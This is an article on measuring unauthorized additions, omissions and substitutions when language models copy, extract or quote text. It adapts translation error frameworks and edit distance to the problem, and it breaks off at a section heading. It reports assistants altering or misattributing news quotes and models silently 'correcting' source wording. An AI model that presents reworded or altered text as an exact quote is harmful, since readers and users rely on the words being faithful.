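# Measuring unauthorized additions and omissions in AI copy and extraction tasks

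## Verbatim tasks and translation error analysis

A verbatim task is a task whose correct output repeats some or all of a given text exactly. Users often give language models such tasks, asking them to copy a serial number from an email into a form, extract a clause from a contract or quote a speaker. The text the model works from is the source, and the text it returns is the output. A near-verbatim task also allows changes that the instruction names, such as a new file format. Any other difference between the source and the output is an unauthorized change. It may be an addition (output text with no counterpart in the source), an omission (source text that should be in the output but is missing) or a substitution (different text in the same place).

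The translation industry has classified and counted errors of this kind since the 1990s. Its best-known framework is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which evaluators mark each error in a translation and give it a type and a severity. MQM's error types include addition and omission, so it is a natural candidate for measuring how language models change text they should have copied exactly. It is difficult to apply to copying, however, because it was made for translation, where nearly every word of the source has to be replaced.

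### Four kinds of task

The simplest verbatim task is copying a string. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this by giving a model a row of digits, such as 011010101010100, and asking for the same row back. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports that leading models that copy random strings accurately fail on repetitive ones. For example, one model, Qwen3.5, returned 79,984 characters when asked to copy 300 b's. In ordinary use, the string is more likely to be a setting in a configuration file that an agent (a model that operates other software) must pass to another program.

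In extraction, the model returns one passage of a longer text. A prompt in *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) has a model pick out a clause's key terms and its references to other clauses, and adds "Do not modify the text of the clause." Quotation is also a form of extraction. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models answer clinical questions from four medical guidelines and attach a short word-for-word quote to each claim so that a clinician could check it on the spot. They accepted quotes that matched the guideline character for character, differed only in capitals, minor symbols or formatting, or marked a cut with an ellipsis. Every quote from claude-opus-5 passed, compared with 69.0% from the smaller claude-haiku-4.5.

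The wording of a request also affects how quotation errors should be interpreted. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) tested models on reporting parents' concerns from interview transcripts. The share of quotes that appeared word for word in the transcript ranged from 40.6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 95.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2. But the instruction asked for concerns in the parent's own words without saying that quotes had to be verbatim, so some of the inexact quotes may reflect a reasonable reading of a loose instruction. The test also covered only ten transcripts.

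Format conversion is a near-verbatim task. In a second test, Wen and colleagues give the model a comma-separated list of readings from a simulated physics experiment and ask for a Python list, the form a plotting program needs. The model may add the brackets Python requires, but it must not round or skip any readings.

The last kind is editing one part of a document while leaving the rest unchanged. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) uses real documents, including the accounting ledger of a non-profit called Hack Club. One edit converts the ledger's amounts to euros. Only the amounts should change, so a wrong date or a missing entry appears among dozens of changes that the user asked for. Laban and colleagues point out that people who delegate such work may lack the time or expertise to review every change.

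### Who depends on exact text

An API key is a string that a program sends to an online service to identify itself. The service will reject a key with one wrong character, so the error is easy to notice. Errors in prose are harder to notice. A model that replaces a defined term with a near-synonym while extracting a contract clause can introduce a discrepancy, and the result will still read like a contract. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a benchmark built from contracts with planted discrepancies, describes how inconsistent definitions of key terms make a contract hard to enforce, and how conflicting deadlines or penalties lead to disputes.

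A medical record may be wrong and still need exact reproduction. For example, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) write in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* that a system extracting clinical notes should preserve the symptoms a patient reported even where they conflict with medical knowledge. Their experiments suggest that models often fail to preserve such claims. They wrote pairs of documents that differed only in the central claim, which agreed with what the models had learned in one version and contradicted it in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarized only 66.7% of the contradicting documents faithfully, 32.3 percentage points below its rate on the agreeing ones. These figures are for summaries and do not carry over to copying, but they give a reason to expect that some unauthorized changes are systematic "corrections" and will cluster around sensitive content.

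### How evaluators mark and score a translation

Translation evaluation can be holistic or analytic. Holistic evaluators judge the text as a whole, for instance by rating how well it meets expectations for accuracy, while analytic evaluators find and count individual errors. Analytic evaluation takes more labor, as Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt (2014) acknowledge in *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)*, but it produces a list of specific errors to fix.

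MQM has mostly been used for analytic evaluation. A World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) community group develops the framework, and W3C's *MQM Terminology* divides an evaluation into one manual stage, error annotation, and three automatic ones. According to TTT's *Preliminary Stage*, part of an online MQM tutorial, a project manager must supply two things before annotation can start: the specification (the stated and agreed requirements for the translation) and a metric that fits it. The metric consists of the error types that matter for the job, the severity levels, a scoring method and a pass mark. Someone also has to split the source and the translation into segments, typically sentences, and line them up side by side.

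The annotator, whom the tutorial expects to be a professional translator, then reads through the paired segments. For each error, TTT's *Error-Annotation Stage* (2025) prescribes these steps:

1. Select the segment that contains the error.
2. Highlight the wrong words, in the source or in the translation. This stretch of text is the error span.
3. Choose an error type and a severity level from the menus that the metric provides.
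4. Add a note if one is needed, and save the annotation.

Software then weights the errors by type and severity, adjusts the total penalty for the length of the text, and compares the score with the pass mark.

Translation errors are usually graded at three levels of severity. In 2011, O'Brien's *Towards a dynamic quality evaluation model for translation* compared eleven quality models, eight from companies that buy translations and three public ones, and found general agreement on what the levels mean. A minor error is noticeable but not misleading, a major error damages the meaning, and a critical error also affects, for example, the product's usability, the company's liability or the customer's health. On average, a translation could contain three minor errors per thousand words and still pass, but a single critical error failed it.

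This annotation is expensive and qualified evaluators are scarce, so they normally annotate a sample and extrapolate to the whole document. TTT warns that samples under 250 words are too uncertain for the usual scoring method, which works best on samples of 500 to 5,000 words. Verbatim tasks avoid much of this problem because a computer can compare every character of the output with the source at almost no cost. However, comparing characters does not measure how much each difference matters.

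### From the LISA QA Model to ISO 5060

Before the 1990s, a translation review was usually one bilingual person's opinion, and opinions differed. Lommel and colleagues give the example of translating from English into Korean, which has many levels of formality. If nobody has said which level to use, one reviewer may find the translation very good and another may find it inadequate. Companies adapting software for foreign markets wanted a score instead, which they could use to accept or reject a delivered translation.

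The Localization Industry Standards Association (LISA), a trade body, responded with the LISA QA Model, developed in the 1990s and last updated in 2006. In 2001, the engineering association SAE International released SAE J2450, a shorter scheme for car service manuals. Both schemes listed error types with severity levels and penalties. Lommel and colleagues explain that under either scheme, a dropped "not" in a critical instruction would count for more than "recieve" in place of "receive". Companies widely adopted both schemes, applied them to kinds of text they were not designed for, and modified them until scores were no longer comparable between firms. A translation that scored 99% under one version might score 93% under another.

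LISA was working on a more flexible successor when it became insolvent and closed in April 2011. One of the people on that project took the idea to the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, where it became MQM, with European Union funding. In *Multidimensional Quality Metrics*, Lommel, Burchardt and Uszkoreit describe building the framework from an analysis of more than twenty existing metrics. By November 2013 their catalog had 108 types of issue. MQM is a shared vocabulary from which each project assembles its own metric, usually with no more than twelve types, chosen according to its specification. For example, omission is an error in a full translation but not necessarily in subtitles, which have to leave things out.

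MQM's developers later revised its top level with the working group for a new international standard. W3C's *MQM Top Level (October 2020)* lists addition and omission under accuracy, along with mistranslation and untranslated text, and lists punctuation under a separate heading, linguistic conventions.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 5060:2024 in February 2024. Slator's *New ISO Standard 5060 Focuses on Human Evaluation to Ensure Translation Quality* lists its seven main error categories as terminology, accuracy, linguistic conventions, style, locale conventions (local formats for things like dates), audience appropriateness, and design and markup. Each error is minor, major or critical. The text of the standard, ISO's *Translation services*, covers human evaluation of translations by people and by machines, with or without human correction afterwards,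 and excludes automatic scoring. The guidance can also help people evaluate source texts intended for translation, but the stated scope goes no further. The W3C group aims to update MQM for large language models. However, according to W3C's *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group*, the intended use is translation by these models, which doesn't cover copying or extraction.

### A thirteen-word example

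Warfarin is a drug that prevents blood clots. Too much of it can cause dangerous bleeding. Suppose a model has to copy this 13-word instruction into a patient's record, exactly as it stands:

"Take 5 mg of warfarin daily; do not exceed 10 mg per day."

Here are four outputs that all fail:

| Output | Text | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A | Take 5 mg of warfarin daily; do not exceed 10 mg per day. Consult your doctor. | adds a sentence |
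| B | Take 5 mg of warfarin daily; do exceed 10 mg per day. | drops "not" |
| C | Take 50 mg of warfarin daily; do not exceed 10 mg per day. | has "50 mg" for "5 mg" |
| D | Take 5 mg of warfarin daily, do not exceed 10 mg per day. | has a comma for the semicolon |

An evaluator trained on MQM could easily name these errors. A is an addition, B an omission, C a mistranslation (MQM's closest category to a substitution), and D a punctuation error. B and C are surely critical, since a patient following B would exceed the limit and C multiplies the dose by ten. D is minor. A's severity is harder to judge because the advice is sound and will probably hurt nobody, but the record now attributes to the prescriber something they never wrote.

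A character count is a very poor measure of severity here. C and D each differ from the source by one character, so the count gives a tenfold overdose the same score as a stray comma. It gives A a much worse score than either because A adds a whole sentence. The main reason to use a framework that grades severity is to avoid these misrankings.

MQM's notion of accuracy measures whether meaning is preserved, although its wording also seems to fit verbatim tasks. W3C defines it as the degree to which a translation reflects the source's meaning "with nothing added, deleted, or changed", apart from differences that the specification authorizes. An evaluator could therefore call a German version of the warfarin instruction perfect, even though it would share little with the English apart from the numbers, the units and the name of the drug. D is almost perfect by the same standard, but it is wrong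 if the task was to reproduce the string.

Translators sometimes handle text that must not change. Their software stores earlier translations and reuses them when the same sentence recurs in the same context, and translators are normally told not to edit these matches. One of the company models in O'Brien's comparison excludes errors in such matches from the translator's score, on the grounds that penalizing the translator for them would be unfair. It therefore offers no precedent for measuring how well someone preserved fixed text.

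Translation error analysis was designed for text that has to change, but its error types and severity levels seem transferable to verbatim tasks, where the text must stay the same. Its pass marks seem less likely to transfer, since an allowance of three minor errors per thousand words makes no sense for an API key.

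## When a change to the text is unauthorized

W3C's definition of accuracy requires that nothing be added, deleted or changed, except for "any differences authorized by translation specifications". In a verbatim task, most of the difficult cases depend on this exception. A computer can list every difference between the source and the output, but someone still has to decide which ones the specification allows.

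### Source, output and specification

Whether a change is unauthorized depends on the source, the output and the specification. Suppose a letter contains "when you recieve the goods" and a model returns "when you receive the goods". The correction is unauthorized if the user asked for an exact copy, but required if the user asked for a copy with the spelling fixed. The source and output are the same in both cases, so comparing them cannot show whether the change was authorized.

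More formally, a specification P assigns to each source s a set of acceptable outputs, P(s). For an exact copy, the set contains only s. For a copy with corrected spelling, it contains the corrected text and excludes s. If the user doesn't care whether quotation marks are straight or curly, it contains several texts. An output outside the set fails because it contains an unauthorized change or lacks a requested one. A benchmark should count these failures separately, since a model that changes too little has a different problem from one that changes too much.

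A faithful translation can also be wrong. A 2018 draft list of MQM issue types from the W3C group gives the example of a service manual for a British car, which has its steering wheel on the right. For American readers, the translator has to swap left and right in the descriptions of some parts.

W3C's terminology also distinguishes an issue from an error. An issue is a potential error, typically one that software has found and no human evaluator has examined yet. In these terms, a character-by-character comparison produces a list of issues, and an issue becomes an error only after someone checks it against the specification.

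ISO 5060 follows the same principle. Carina Balbo explains in *ISO 5060:2024*, an article for a British translation trade association, that evaluators classify errors by compliance with the project's specifications rather than their own preferences. An evaluator who dislikes curly quotation marks therefore cannot mark them as errors unless the specifications exclude them.

This works well when there is a detailed specification. A translation project has a document for this purpose, but a chatbot user may type a single sentence. W3C's definition of a requirement covers any need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied, or obligatory", so an unstated rule can be a requirement. Unstated rules are harder to apply, though, because people may disagree about whether they were implied.

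### Three levels of strictness

Most specifications for verbatim tasks can start from one of three levels of strictness.

**Byte identity** requires the bytes that store the output to match those of the source exactly. This suits API keys, passwords and program code, but it is too strict for most prose, because texts that look the same can consist of different bytes. For example, in Unicode, the standard for encoding text, "é" can be a single character or a plain "e" followed by a separate accent.

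**Normalized identity.** The output o must match the source s after both go through the same normalization N, so that N(s) = N(o). Evaluators should state N in advance, since they could otherwise raise or lower the scores by choosing it after seeing the outputs.

A common choice is NFKC, a standard Unicode procedure that merges variants of the same character. It treats the two forms of "é" as equal, as well as ordinary digits and the wide digits common in Chinese and Japanese typesetting. But it also turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, so "10² cells" and "102 cells" become identical. Removing spaces carries a similar risk in English, where it makes "now here" equal to "nowhere", but less risk in Chinese, which does not put spaces between words. A normalization that is safe for one kind of text may therefore hide real errors in another.

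**Content identity.** At this level, the output must keep the source's content but put it in the format the instruction names. For example, if a model converts a comma-separated list of measurements into a Python list, a program can compare the values in both. Someone first has to decide what counts as content. The numbers 5.0 and 5 are equal, but as measurements they differ, because 5.0 implies precision to a tenth. The program must also check the format, or an unconverted list would pass.

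One document may need more than one level. If a model is converting the amounts in a ledger to euros, the account numbers might need byte identity while the descriptions need only normalized identity. The amounts need a separate check of the arithmetic.

### Six hard cases

All six changes in the table below fail byte identity. They also fail normalized identity if the normalization only applies NFKC and removes spaces. A specification could add a rule to allow any of them, but each rule would also allow some changes that matter.

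| Change | Rule that would allow it | Harmful change the rule could also allow |
|---|---|---|
| "recieve" becomes "receive" | Accept spelling corrections | An unusual surname "corrected" to a common one |
| Straight quotation marks become curly | Treat all quotation marks as equal | Program code that no longer runs |
| "ther-" and "apy" on two lines become "therapy" | Ignore hyphens at line ends | "re-sign the lease" becomes "resign the lease" |
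| The output opens with "Here is the text:" | Ignore text around the copy | Advice that a reader takes for part of the source |
| An ellipsis replaces some words of a quotation | Accept marked cuts | A cut that removes "not" |
| "03/04/2026" becomes "2026-04-03" | Compare dates by value | A swapped day and month |

Of all changes, users are most likely to welcome a corrected typo. However, the model has to guess what is a typo, and the guess is much safer for "recieve" than for a name. Some readers, such as a lawyer checking whether two copies of a contract are the same, also need to see the mistake. Unless the user has allowed corrections, a silent correction is unauthorized, even if it does no harm. The model could instead copy the typo and point it out separately.

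Changing straight quotation marks to curly ones affects only the typography of an essay, but a Python program with that change will not run. A specification can deal with this by treating straight and curly marks as the same in prose and different in code.

Keeping a line-end hyphen in a copy may be worse than removing it. If a scanned page splits "therapy" across two lines, a reader who wants running text doesn't want "ther-apy" in the middle of a line, because the hyphen is part of the page layout. In a few words, such as "re-sign", the hyphen may also be part of the word. A checking program could accept the word with or without the hyphen, and refer it to a person if both forms exist and mean different things.

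An opening such as "Here is the text:" makes it unclear where the output begins. Someone reading a chat window will skip it, but a program that saves the whole response to a file will save it too. Checking only that the source appears somewhere in the response is too lenient, because that would also pass output A from the warfarin example, which ends with "Consult your doctor." It is safer to ask the model to mark the start and end of the copy, and then to compare only the text between the markers with the source.

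By convention, a writer may shorten a quotation if an ellipsis marks the cut. Zhang and colleagues accepted such cuts in their test of quotes from medical guidelines. A program can check a shortened quote by splitting it at the ellipsis and looking for the pieces in the source, in the right order. But this version of the warfarin instruction would pass: "Take 5 mg of warfarin daily; do … exceed 10 mg per day." The cut is marked and every remaining word is correct, yet the quote means the opposite of what the prescriber wrote. An evaluator can catch this error only by judging whether the meaning has changed, which translation evaluators are trained to do.

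Dates have a similar problem of interpretation. In extraction, a model should rewrite "03/04/2026" if the user's form requires another format, and leave it alone if the user wants the date as written. The correct conversion depends on whether the source means 3 April, as in Britain, or March 4, as in the United States. If the source doesn't make this clear, nobody can verify that the converted date is the same as the original, and the model should return the original string along with any conversion.

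### Altered quotations in news answers

People who ask an AI assistant about the news rarely say that any quotes must be exact, but journalists expect exactness anyway. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a guide to the errors that assistants make, the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). According to the guide, attributing a verbatim quote to someone can have legal consequences and "implies a much higher expectation of exactitude than simple paraphrasing". A good quote contains the speaker's exact words in the same order.

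AI assistants have often failed to quote sources accurately. In February 2025, the BBC published a review in which its journalists assessed AI answers. Nieman Lab, a Harvard site that covers journalism, reported that 13% of the quotes attributed to BBC articles had been altered or did not appear in the article.

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) extended the work to 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. The broadcasters asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions, with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then checked whether any direct quotes matched the cited source and were attributed to the right speaker. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes, 12% had significant problems in those quotes. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least often.

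The BBC's 13% and the EBU's 12% do not show a trend, because the first is a share of quotes and the second is a share of answers. The EBU figure also includes accurate quotes attributed to the wrong person, such as a remark by Ukraine's economy minister that ChatGPT credited to Volodymyr Zelensky. The share of answers with altered wording must therefore differ somewhat from 12%.

Individual examples show more clearly what assistants change. In a BBC article about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, a union leader said that her members could not afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Perplexity quoted her as objecting to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". Hardly any of the wording is hers, but an evaluator who checked only the meaning might mark little besides the change from "savage" to the weaker "drastic".

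Other changes went further. Perplexity changed the European Parliament's statement that the criteria for joining the European Union "are not up for negotiation" to say that they "remain unmet". When Gemini quoted a line from a satirical Radio France segment, it changed the colloquial "c'était pas" ("it wasn't") to the more formal "ce n'est pas" ("it isn't") and added "non, non" at the end. The change to formal grammar is a silent correction, like changing "recieve" to "receive", but it also changes how the speaker sounds.

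A quote may also have more than one possible source. ChatGPT reported that Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, had described American tariffs as a "stupid trade war". His words were "It's a very stupid thing to do". Several news outlets had written that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, quoting only that word, and the evaluator thought ChatGPT's error probably came from there. ChatGPT changed the words if the source is the speech, but mainly moved a quotation mark if the source is those news reports. A specification for quotations should therefore state whether the source is the speaker or the article.

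Eighteen of the broadcasters worked in languages other than English, and an answer in Finnish cannot repeat an English speaker's exact words. Translated quotes can therefore be judged only by whether they preserve the meaning, so MQM's definition of accuracy applies to them directly.

Copying the words correctly is also not enough if the assistant doesn't show that they are copied. The evaluator from the American broadcaster NPR found that Perplexity had not used quotation marks to separate direct quotes from paraphrase, and noted that this could count as plagiarism. A program that ignores punctuation would not detect the missing quotation marks.

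These percentages describe systems that are now old. The broadcasters collected the answers in May and June 2025 from the free versions of the assistants, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The EBU was still citing the study in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that the best newer chatbots correctly answered over 90% of multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reporting, but choosing the right fact from a list is a different task from reproducing someone's words.

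### Quotes from parent-teacher interviews

*Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* used a rule that a computer can apply. The models read interview transcripts and drafted education plans for children with special needs. For each concern a parent had raised, they had to fill a "raw_quote" field with the parent's own words. The researchers normalized each quote and its transcript with Unicode NFKC and removed the spaces. A quote counted as verbatim if it then appeared unbroken in the transcript.

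| Who selected the quotes | Found verbatim | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 17 of 17 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38 of 40 | 95.0% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 34 of 36 | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 of 32 | 46.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 13 of 32 | 40.6% |

When the researchers also ignored punctuation, GPT-5.4 and Gemini both rose to 59.4%, or 19 quotes out of 32. Punctuation alone therefore explains four of GPT-5.4's 17 failures and six of Gemini's 19. The other 13 quotes from each model must have had different wording or joined separate passages of the transcript. The test cannot distinguish between these, and it would reject even a cut marked with an ellipsis.

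GPT-5.4 generated all ten test transcripts. The difference of two quotes between GPT-5.4 and Gemini is too small to mean anything. The gap between those two models and the other two is much larger and probably reflects a real difference in how they handled this request. Whether that difference would appear with real parents is unknown.

### Were the changed quotes errors?

On a strict reading of the specification, a reworded quote broke no rule, since the instruction didn't require exact copies. Under ISO 5060's approach, an evaluator who marked it wrong could be enforcing a personal preference. Another ordinary reason to reword was that the transcripts imitated natural speech, with fillers and self-corrections that a person taking notes at a meeting would usually leave out. Two of the models copied nearly everything and the other two copied less than half, which is some evidence that the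 instruction was ambiguous.

On the other hand, W3C's definition of a requirement includes expectations that are "generally implied", and a quotation strongly implies that the words are exact. The name "raw_quote" also suggests that the text should be verbatim. The experts' answers were all verbatim, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the experts were correcting drafts by another model, GPT-5.5. A teacher who reads the finished plan will also assume that the parent said the quoted words, and cannot tell from the plan alone that a model reworded them.

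The implied rule seems the better guide for changes of wording, because presenting a sentence as a quote asserts that someone said it, and that can be false whatever the instruction was. The argument is much weaker for punctuation. Speech has no punctuation, so the transcriber chooses it. For quotes from speech, 59.4% is therefore a fairer figure for GPT-5.4 than 46.9%. The stricter figure would be right for quotes from a contract, where the drafter chose the punctuation.

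Even the fairer figure is weak evidence of how well GPT-5.4 can copy, because a model that tidied a parent's sentence might have reproduced it perfectly if asked to. Rerunning the same transcripts with an explicit instruction to copy word for word would show whether the model changed the text because it couldn't copy exactly or because it hadn't been told to. The researchers also trained a small model, Breeze-7B, on 582 example plans in which verbatim quotes were the convention, and its share of verbatim quotes rose from 25.0% to 81.0%. The examples may have taught it the rule that the instruction left out, or they may have made it better at copying.

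## Defining and counting additions, omissions and substitutions

Once a specification defines which differences are errors, an evaluator has to sort the errors into types and count them. This was easy in the warfarin example because each output contained a single change. In a longer text, two evaluators who agree about every difference can still report different numbers of omissions if they define an omission differently or disagree about where one error ends and the next begins.

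### MQM's definitions

W3C's 2018 draft list of issue types defines an addition as text in the translation that is "not present in the source", and an omission as source content missing from the translation. Its examples are a piece of another translation pasted in by accident, for addition, and a missing paragraph, for omission. Omission has a subtype for missing placeholders, such as the variable in "Number of lives remaining: $lifeNumber", which a program replaces with a number when it displays the message.

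Other versions of MQM word these definitions differently, and the wording matters for copying. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted MQM for machine translation research and defined an addition as information that is not in the source. If a model copies a paragraph twice, the second copy adds text but no information, so this definition doesn't cover it. Read strictly, W3C's definition doesn't either, since the source contains that text. For verbatim tasks it is better to define an addition as output text with no counterpart of its own in the source. The second copy then counts as an addition, because the source paragraph is already matched to the first copy.

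Mistranslation is a much broader type, covering any content that misrepresents the source. Its subtypes include wrong numbers, names and dates. Its boundary with omission is unclear. In W3C's example of a mistranslation, the source says not to give doses of a medicine above 200 mg, but the translation drops the "not" and tells the reader to give them. Output B in the warfarin example has almost the same error, yet it looks like an omission.

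Both labels are reasonable. Languages express negation in different ways, sometimes inside a verb, so someone evaluating a translation compares the meanings of the two sentences and finds that one reverses the other. Someone evaluating a copy can point to the missing word, so omission is the more natural label. A benchmark that borrows MQM's types should choose which label to use in advance, or its count of omissions will depend on the annotator.

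Professional annotators also depart from their instructions when classifying errors in function words, such as articles and prepositions. Lommel, Burchardt and colleagues (2014), in *Using a New Analytic Measure for the Annotation and Analysis*, published the first results from applying MQM to machine translation, with annotators from nine translation companies. The scheme had a grammar category for function words, but annotators tended to mark missing or superfluous ones as accuracy errors instead. In response, the researchers split the grammar category into missing, extraneous and incorrect function words, which correspond to omissions, additions and substitutions.

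Automatic detection also picks up other kinds of error. *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary* (2022) tested a program that flags additions and omissions in translations. Expert raters judged that more than 10% of the spans it marked in Chinese–English translations contained some other accuracy error, such as a mistranslation.

### Which types still apply in one language

MQM's accuracy types assume that the source and output are in different languages. When both are in the same language, some types keep their meaning, some merge, and the meaning of one reverses.

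| MQM type | Meaning in a translation | Status in a verbatim task |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Text that the source lacks | Unchanged |
| Omission | Source content that the translation lacks | Unchanged |
| Mistranslation | Content that misrepresents the source | Part of substitution, which also includes harmless rewording |
| Over-translation | Wording more specific than the source | A kind of substitution |
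| Under-translation | Wording less specific than the source | A kind of substitution |
| Untranslated | Text left in the source language by mistake | Correct, unless the instruction asked for a change |
| Should not have been translated | A change to text that had to stay as it was | Any change to the source text |

Researchers use "over-translation" and "under-translation" in two ways. Some use them to mean additions and omissions, but in MQM they mean that a translation is more or less specific than the source. W3C's example of over-translation is rendering "boy" with a word that applies only to young boys, and its example of under-translation is rendering a particular type of military officer with a word for officers in general. Such shifts are sometimes unavoidable because languages divide up concepts differently, and W3C does not count those as errors. This exception never applies to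 copying, since the exact word is already in the source, so replacing "warfarin" with "a blood thinner" is always a substitution in a verbatim task. MQM's term "under-translation" is still useful for describing the damage, because the reader no longer knows which drug to take.

Of MQM's accuracy types, the one in the last row of the table is closest to a verbatim task. W3C's example is a Japanese translation that writes "Apple Computers" in Japanese characters when it should have kept the English name. Another type covers a translator who had to match quotations to the 1957 edition of a book but used the 1943 edition. W3C classifies this as a fluency error, an inconsistency with an external reference. MQM therefore has categories for text that must not change, but they are scattered and cover special cases.

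Fluency errors are problems that a reader can find in the output alone, such as bad grammar or spelling. Under W3C's draft, evaluators may not use this category for problems they can detect only by comparing the output with the source. Silently correcting "recieve" to "receive" must therefore count as an accuracy error, because the output looks perfect by itself. If a model instead copies "recieve" faithfully, an MQM evaluator could mark a spelling error even though the copy is correct. Evaluators of verbatim tasks should therefore ignore fluency problems copied from the source.

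Additions are easier to judge in a copy than in a translation. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, examined the extra text that language models produce in commercial translation. It ranged from models explaining themselves, through risky inventions, to explanations that a good human translator might also have added for foreign readers. Lommel and colleagues found that human translators were more likely than the machine translation systems of 2013 to add information, perhaps to make the text easier to understand. Evaluators of translations must separate helpful additions from the rest. In a verbatim task, a helpful explanation inside the copied text is as unauthorized as an invention, although it may do less harm.

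### Agreement between taxonomies

Evaluators of summaries and other machine-written text have their own lists of errors. In *Towards a Consensus Taxonomy for Annotating Errors in Automatically Generated Text*, Huidrom and Belz (2023) compared fifteen such lists. Ten were for machine translation, two for summaries, two for text generated from data and one for descriptions of program code. The lists ranged from five to 45 error types.

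Huidrom and Belz set aside errors of form, such as bad grammar, and grouped the remaining types by what they seemed to describe. They found "virtually complete agreement" at the top level, where errors of content divide into omission, addition and substitution. There was less agreement on subtypes. Their final taxonomy has 15 types, and they define the three main ones partly by how an editor would fix the error:

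- **Omission:** the output lacks content that it should have, and nothing in the output is a failed attempt to convey it. The fix is to add something.
- **Addition:** the output has content that it should not have, and the content is not a failed attempt to convey anything in the input. The fix is to remove something.
- **Substitution:** the output conveys some of the input's content wrongly. The fix is to replace something.

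The agreement is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because Huidrom and Belz added the general category of substitution themselves to complete the taxonomy. The lists they reviewed had narrower types that fit under it, such as wrong word choice. One list also treated omission and addition as a single type. The researchers had not yet tested whether annotators could apply the new taxonomy consistently.

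Even so, additions, omissions and substitutions are a sensible basis for classifying errors in verbatim tasks, since an output that doesn't match its source must lack something, contain something extra or have something different in its place. Huidrom and Belz limited their taxonomy to tasks where the input largely determines the output, and copying is the extreme case. They argue that in these tasks it matters whether the input supports a statement, not whether the statement is true.

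Two of the taxonomy's subtypes of substitution cover both ways to fail an editing task. "Should Be Verbatim" means that the output rewords something it should have copied, and "Should Not Be Verbatim" means that it copies something it should have changed. If a model is converting a ledger's amounts to euros, rewording a description is an error of the first type and leaving an amount in dollars is an error of the second. The taxonomy also has separate labels for errors that affect a name, a number or a negation, which would distinguish output C's wrong dose from a harmless synonym. It leaves out errors of form, which probably include output D's comma.

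### Edit distance, step by step

The three kinds of fix correspond to the three operations of edit distance, a standard way for a computer to compare two sequences. The edit distance between a source and an output is the smallest number of units (words or characters) that a program must delete, insert or replace to turn the source into the output. A deletion corresponds to an omission, an insertion to an addition and a replacement to a substitution. Edit distance is also called Levenshtein distance, after the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein, who introduced it in 1965.

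The program builds up the answer from the beginnings of the two texts. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i words of the source and the first j words of the output. If one of these beginnings is empty, the distance is the length of the other, so D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. In every other case, D(i, j) is the smallest of three numbers:

- D(i−1, j) + 1, if the output omits source word i
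- D(i, j−1) + 1, if output word j is an addition
- D(i−1, j−1) + c, if the two words correspond, where c is 0 for identical words and 1 for different ones

The rule works because every alignment must end in one of these three ways. The program only has to add the penalty for the last step to a distance it has already calculated.

The table below compares part of the warfarin instruction, "do not exceed 10", with output B's version, "do exceed 10". Each cell gives the distance between the words up to that row and the words up to that column.

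| Source ↓ / Output → | (start) | do | exceed | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(start)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **do** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **not** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **exceed** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **10** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

For the cell in row "not" and column "exceed", coming from above or from the left gives 1 + 1 = 2. Coming diagonally gives 0 + 1 = 1, since "not" and "exceed" are different words. The cell contains the smallest of these values, 1. The bottom right cell gives the distance for the whole phrase, which is also 1.

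To find the alignment, the program starts at the bottom right and works back to the top left, checking at each cell which neighbor produced the number. Here it moves diagonally past "10" and "exceed", which match. It then moves straight up from row "not" to row "do", which means the output omits "not". A final diagonal step matches "do" with "do". Because the alignment locates each change, it is more useful than the score from an overlap metric such as ROUGE, which measures how much wording two texts share.

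Longer texts have more errors simply because they have more words. Researchers in speech recognition therefore divide the number of word edits by the length of the correct text, which gives the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + omissions + additions) / words in the source

The full warfarin instruction has 13 words if punctuation stays attached to the word before it, and 57 characters including spaces. The four outputs score as follows:

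| Output | Change | Word edits | Word error rate | Character edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | adds "Consult your doctor." | 3 | 23.1% | 21 |
| B | drops "not" | 1 | 7.7% | 4 |
| C | has "50 mg" for "5 mg" | 1 | 7.7% | 1 |
| D | has a comma for the semicolon | 1 | 7.7% | 1 |

Counting words measures severity as badly as counting characters does, because B, C and D get the same score although D is harmless and the other two are dangerous. Character counts differ between B and C only because "not" and its space take up four characters. If the source had said "never exceed", dropping "never" would have removed six characters, with the same effect on the patient.

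Word and character error rates can also exceed 100%, because there is no limit to how much text a model can add. When Qwen3.5 returned 79,984 characters instead of 300 b's, it made at least 79,684 additions, a character error rate of more than 26,000%. One such output can dominate a benchmark's average, so benchmarks that use these rates should cap them or also report the median.

### What the alignment leaves undecided

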